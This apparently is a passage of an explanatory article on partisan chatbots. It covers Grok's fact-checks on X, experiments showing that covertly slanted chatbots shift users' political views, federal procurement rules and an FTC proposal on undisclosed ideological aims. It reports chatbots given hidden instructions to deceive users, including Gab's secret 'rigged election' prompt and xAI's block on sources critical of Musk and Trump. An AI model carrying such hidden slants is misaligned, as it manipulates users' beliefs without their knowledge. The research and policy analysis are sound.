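Grok answers requests to check posts on X far more often than the main alternative, Community Notes, displays a correction. Volunteers write these notes, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok to check. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X had displayed one on 3.3%. Grok had given about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note, though the sample overstates Grok's coverage because it contains only posts on which someone had called for Grok. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median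 displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the programme's activity from the three months before Grok arrived on X and compared the projection with the next three months. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection, though other changes on X could have contributed. If Grok is the cause, X is replacing Community Notes, which is slow and requires some agreement across political lines, with a faster system that has no such requirement.

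Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that the fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. By marketing Grok as a political product, Musk may have made even its good corrections less persuasive to people who distrust him.

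### Do people choose a chatbot that agrees with them?

Rozado predicted in March 2023 that people would pick chatbots that confirmed their views and abandon the others. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested the first part of this prediction by letting participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. In the study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

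Liberals and conservatives mostly chose the chatbot that matched their politics, but liberals did so more consistently. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while only about one in nine liberals chose the conservative one. Perhaps some conservatives expected the left-leaning chatbot to be better at checking facts, or were used to chatbots that sound left-leaning. The result is discouraging for a company hoping to sell an anti-woke chatbot, because many of its natural customers and most moderates chose the left-leaning one.

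The experiment also offered no neutral chatbot, though raters from both parties had preferred answers without a slant. People may choose a chatbot that matches their party mainly when their only options are a left-leaning and a right-leaning one.

Outside the laboratory, chatbot users seem only slightly divided by party. ChatGPT is the leading chatbot among both Republicans and Democrats, and the political difference between Grok's and Perplexity's users appeared among people asking for fact-checks on X, an unusually argumentative group. The division may be growing, however. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of OpenAI grew from 1 point to 12, and that gaps were widening for other AI companies. Part of this reflects feelings about AI in general, since 44% of Republicans said they had become more positive about it in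 the past year, against 35% of Democrats. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes Claude as the Democrats' tool among campaign professionals. Claude's maker doesn't sell it as a left-wing product, so if chatbot users do divide by party, they may not do so along the distinction Musk and Torba made between woke and anti-woke chatbots.

Rozado has been half right so far. Many people will choose a chatbot that matches their politics when offered the choice in those terms, but they have not stopped using the ones that lean the other way.

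### How a biased chatbot moves its users

Rozado's larger worry, that sorting would make society more polarised, depends on whether a slanted chatbot changes anyone's mind. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Washington with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to every message, much as Gab did with Arya's system prompt.

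In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed each with the chatbot, and then gave their opinions again. Liberals tend to support one of the topics (multifamily housing or a wildlife law from 1900), and conservatives tend to support the other (acting alone in foreign policy or "covenant" marriages, which are harder to dissolve). Most participants began by asking the chatbot to explain the topic.

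The table shows how much further participants moved than those who talked to the neutral version. Positive numbers are moves in the conservative direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Participants and chatbot | Conservative-backed subject | Liberal-backed subject |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | −0.85* | 0.01 |
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | 0.98* | 1.44* |
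| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −0.79* | 0.20 |
| Republicans, conservative chatbot | 0.19 | 1.42* |

The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a model for answers that come in ordered steps. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient of 1.44 for Democrats with the conservative chatbot gives a ratio of about 4.2, so their odds of a larger move towards the conservative side were about four times those of Democrats with the neutral chatbot.

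Five of the eight results are significant, all in the direction of the chatbot's slant. Republicans had little room to increase their support for a conservative idea, which probably explains one of the three nonsignificant results. The other two, for the liberal chatbot on liberal-backed subjects, arose because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties to the left on those subjects, although it declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass questions. The neutral chatbot may have had a slant that the questionnaire did not detect, or people may view a wildlife law more favorably once they know what it does.

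In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a plan, got the chatbot's comments, discussed the plan with it, and submitted a final version. Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Nearly half of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, while only about 6% had asked for its opinion in the first task.

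These mismatched pairs attracted the most attention, but the matched ones are more relevant to Rozado's prediction. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot and Democrats who used the liberal one both differed significantly from the neutral group on all four parts of the budget, so a like-minded chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. If Americans did choose chatbots that matched their politics, their views might diverge in the same way.

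The mismatched pairs also lend some support to the conservatives who complained about ChatGPT. If more than half of Republicans use a chatbot that leans left, and people move towards a chatbot's view whatever their party, its slant could affect them without their choosing it. The size of that effect is uncertain, because Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots to be partisan on the subjects being discussed, whereas ChatGPT often gives both sides. They also measured opinions straight after the conversation, when any influence would be greatest, and on subjects that few people had thought about before.

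The bias swayed participants who noticed it about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, though this was only a correlation. Warning users that a chatbot is biased may therefore help less than hoped. The experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that a well-known political name affects how people respond, but recognising a name is different from noticing bias during a conversation.

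### Few people ask chatbots about elections

In mid-October, during the 2026 midterm campaign, only 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. In May, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) had reported that 15% of registered voters planned to look for political information this way. The figures may differ because the polls covered different populations and because people often plan more research than they do.

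Of the 8%, two in five (about 3% of adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote, and only some of them would have asked Grok. Grok's preference for Republicans in Convovo's test therefore can't have reached many voters directly, and neither can GPT's preference for Democrats. Far more of the 8% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues (76%) or whether something they had heard was true (71%). Bias in which issues a chatbot brings up would matter more to them than which party it prefers.

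In YouGov's April survey, *AI Usage* (2026), 73% of Americans said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8% said they should. The conservatives who were angry at Grok in November 2025 mostly objected to it recommending Democrats, but the broader public seems to object to chatbots giving voting advice at all.

### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", a term Musk often uses. Its main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may still build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it.

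Defenders of the order can point out that a civil servant summarising public comments, for example, shouldn't get a summary with a hidden slant, and that any customer may set conditions for what it buys. But the government named one side's ideology and covered the other's only under the general rule, so a company that wants the contract has an obvious incentive to check more carefully for left-leaning answers than for right-leaning ones. Doing so would spread the problem with xAI's guidelines for its tutors across the industry.

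In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed to a deal that let each agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging a dollar and Google 47 cents, so the low price is not a sign of special favour. All of them presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies had already asked the government to keep Grok out, citing its record of bigoted and false answers. Grok's answers had also changed sharply three times in the first seven months of 2025 because of a few lines of text. Such instability is a problem for an office that has to treat every citizen alike, even if the answers are neutral on average, though an agency that uses several chatbots can at least compare them.

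### The FTC's proposal on hidden aims

The executive order covers only what the government buys. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy for chatbots sold to anyone. The FTC (2026) argued that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim, because consumers expect objectivity and accuracy. The commission approved the proposal 2–0 and took public comments until 31 July.

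The law firm Steptoe called this a significant new theory. Deception cases usually concern what a company says about its product, and the FTC wants to extend them to how a company designs and trains a model. According to PPC Land, the proposal covers only a deliberate decision to put an undisclosed goal ahead of accuracy, not a model's ordinary errors. A company could also comply by telling users what its model is for, though Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, notes that the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous.

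The proposal would not cover the lean that conservatives complained about in ChatGPT unless someone showed that OpenAI intended it, and nobody has. Gab's early instructions for Arya look like a violation, since Gab promised an unbiased assistant while secretly telling it that the 2020 election was rigged. Gab's later description of Arya as built on conservative principles might be adequate disclosure if users see it often enough. xAI's block on sources critical of Musk and Trump could well be another violation, given how Musk advertised Grok, although xAI blamed a single employee. xAI's July 2025 instruction that Grok treat the media's viewpoints as biased, without telling the user, is a closer call because xAI had published the text on GitHub, although few of Grok's users would look there.

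There is a reasonable case for a rule like this, because users can't inspect a chatbot's system prompt or training examples, and the experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that a slanted chatbot can influence them without their knowledge. It seems fair to hold a company to its claim that its product is truthful, whether the company is Musk's or Altman's.

The FTC's main example, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, is harder to accept. The law is meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems, but the FTC says it appears to force companies to alter their models' output to suit the state's ideology. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering a model this way may be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with state law. But correcting for discrimination can make a model more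 accurate. If a hiring tool marks down women because a company rarely promoted them, removing that penalty may improve its predictions of who will do the job well. Whether such a change counts as suppressing accuracy depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

Political answers raise the same problem. The FTC could show that a chatbot instructed to call climate change a scam is inaccurate, because there is a correct answer to compare it with. There is no correct answer to whether schools should teach critical race theory, so the commission would have to decide for itself which answers a reasonable consumer would have expected. A commission under a Democratic president could decide quite differently and bring its first case against Grok.
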